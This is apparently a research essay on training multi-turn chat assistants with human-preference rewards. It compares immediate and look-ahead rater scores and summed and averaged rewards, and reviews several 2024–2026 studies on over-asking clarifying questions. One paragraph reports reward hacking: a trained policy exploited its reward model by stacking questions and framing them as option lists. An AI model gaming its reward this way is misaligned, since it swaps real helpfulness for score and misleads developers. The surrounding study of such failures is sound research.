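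In a study with 201 real users who wrote short documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the untuned model. The study did not include a model trained on immediate scores, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead. Some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

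Wu and colleagues found a similar drawback when they tested the coding version of their model on unfamiliar material, a set of questions about short passages, some of which were ambiguous.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Untuned Llama | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| Trained on simulated futures | 52.8% | 72.3% |

Training more than tripled the rate of useful questions, but it also raised the rate of unnecessary ones from about 10% to 28%. Double counting cannot explain the second increase, because the method maximizes each turn's score separately and doesn't add scores across turns. The model may have learned to ask questions often because the requests in its training tasks were vague.

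GPT-4o's result is also some evidence against the argument that chatbot developers succeed, despite training as if the discount factor across turns were 0, because raters already take later turns into account. If that were generally true, a leading chatbot should have asked for clarification more often when a question was ambiguous. The result fits raters who favour direct answers better than raters who reliably credit good clarifying questions. However, it comes from one test of a 2024 model, and clarifying an ambiguous question is not always worth the delay.

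### Simulated users and averaged scores in 2026

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares single-turn training on real conversation histories with multi-turn training in which a model writes most or all of the user's messages. Multi-turn training rewards questions that help later in the conversation, which single-turn training does not, but the simulated user's reactions may be unrealistic. Only training with the most human-like simulator consistently matched or improved on single-turn training. This makes the gains from 2024 and 2025 harder to generalise, since those experiments also tested models largely on simulated users.

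The paper also points out that in WildBench, a common test of chatbots, the conversation history is supplied and the model writes only the final reply. An assistant could therefore become much better at asking clarifying questions earlier in a conversation without any change in its score.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy talked to a simulated user, a preference reward model scored each of the policy's replies, and the conversation's reward was the mean of those scores. *MUSE* (2026) also averages per-reply scores, but to train the simulated user instead of the assistant.

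Averaging scores is equivalent to summing them if every conversation has the same number of turns, but can give a different result if the number varies. With immediate scores, asking the useful question and then answering averages (0 + 7) / 2 = 3.5, so the assistant does better by answering at once, which scores 4. With anticipating scores, the same two turns average 7, and adding a pointless question lowers the average to 6.67. Averaging removes the incentive to keep asking, but in this example it favors asking the useful question only if raters look ahead.

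In the experiment, the policy learned to exploit the reward model despite the multi-turn setting. For example, it stacked several questions in one reply and framed questions as lists of options. The same habits appeared in single-turn training, so the reward model evidently overrated such questions even within one reply. Although the result resembles the failure in the last cell of the first table, it is therefore weak evidence about whether the reward model's scores already included future benefits.

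### The missing comparison

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues remark that training pipelines do not yet widely use multi-turn interactions, and public data support this. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for conversations, reports that common preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or of conversations that differ only in the final turn, and proposes generating pairs that differ throughout.

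Multi-turn training has become an active research topic, but it does not have to use human preferences. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains an assistant with GRPO on complete conversations with a simulated user and rewards it for success at the task. The remark therefore probably still holds for people's choices between whole conversations. This conclusion is tentative, because public datasets and research papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial developers do.

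None of these experiments tests both kinds of rater with both uses of the score. Wu and colleagues compared immediate and anticipating scores, but computed both automatically and used both greedily. Lang and colleagues collected labels made by looking ahead from a single reply, but did not add up the scores fitted to them. The experiment with averaged scores did not vary what raters judged.

A direct test would show the same pairs of replies to two groups of people. One group would judge each reply on its own, and the other would judge where it was likely to lead the conversation. The researchers would fit a reward model to each group's choices, then use each model to train two assistants, one greedily and one on summed scores. They would also need to fix or report how each reward model's level varied between prompts, since that variation alone could reverse the results for the assistants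 trained on summed scores.

The assistant trained on summed anticipating scores would be the most informative of the four. If Knox and colleagues are right about what raters judge, a developer would produce this assistant by using an existing reward model to train on whole conversations instead of single replies. Counting how often it asks for information the user has already given would show whether the double counting in the example happens in practice.
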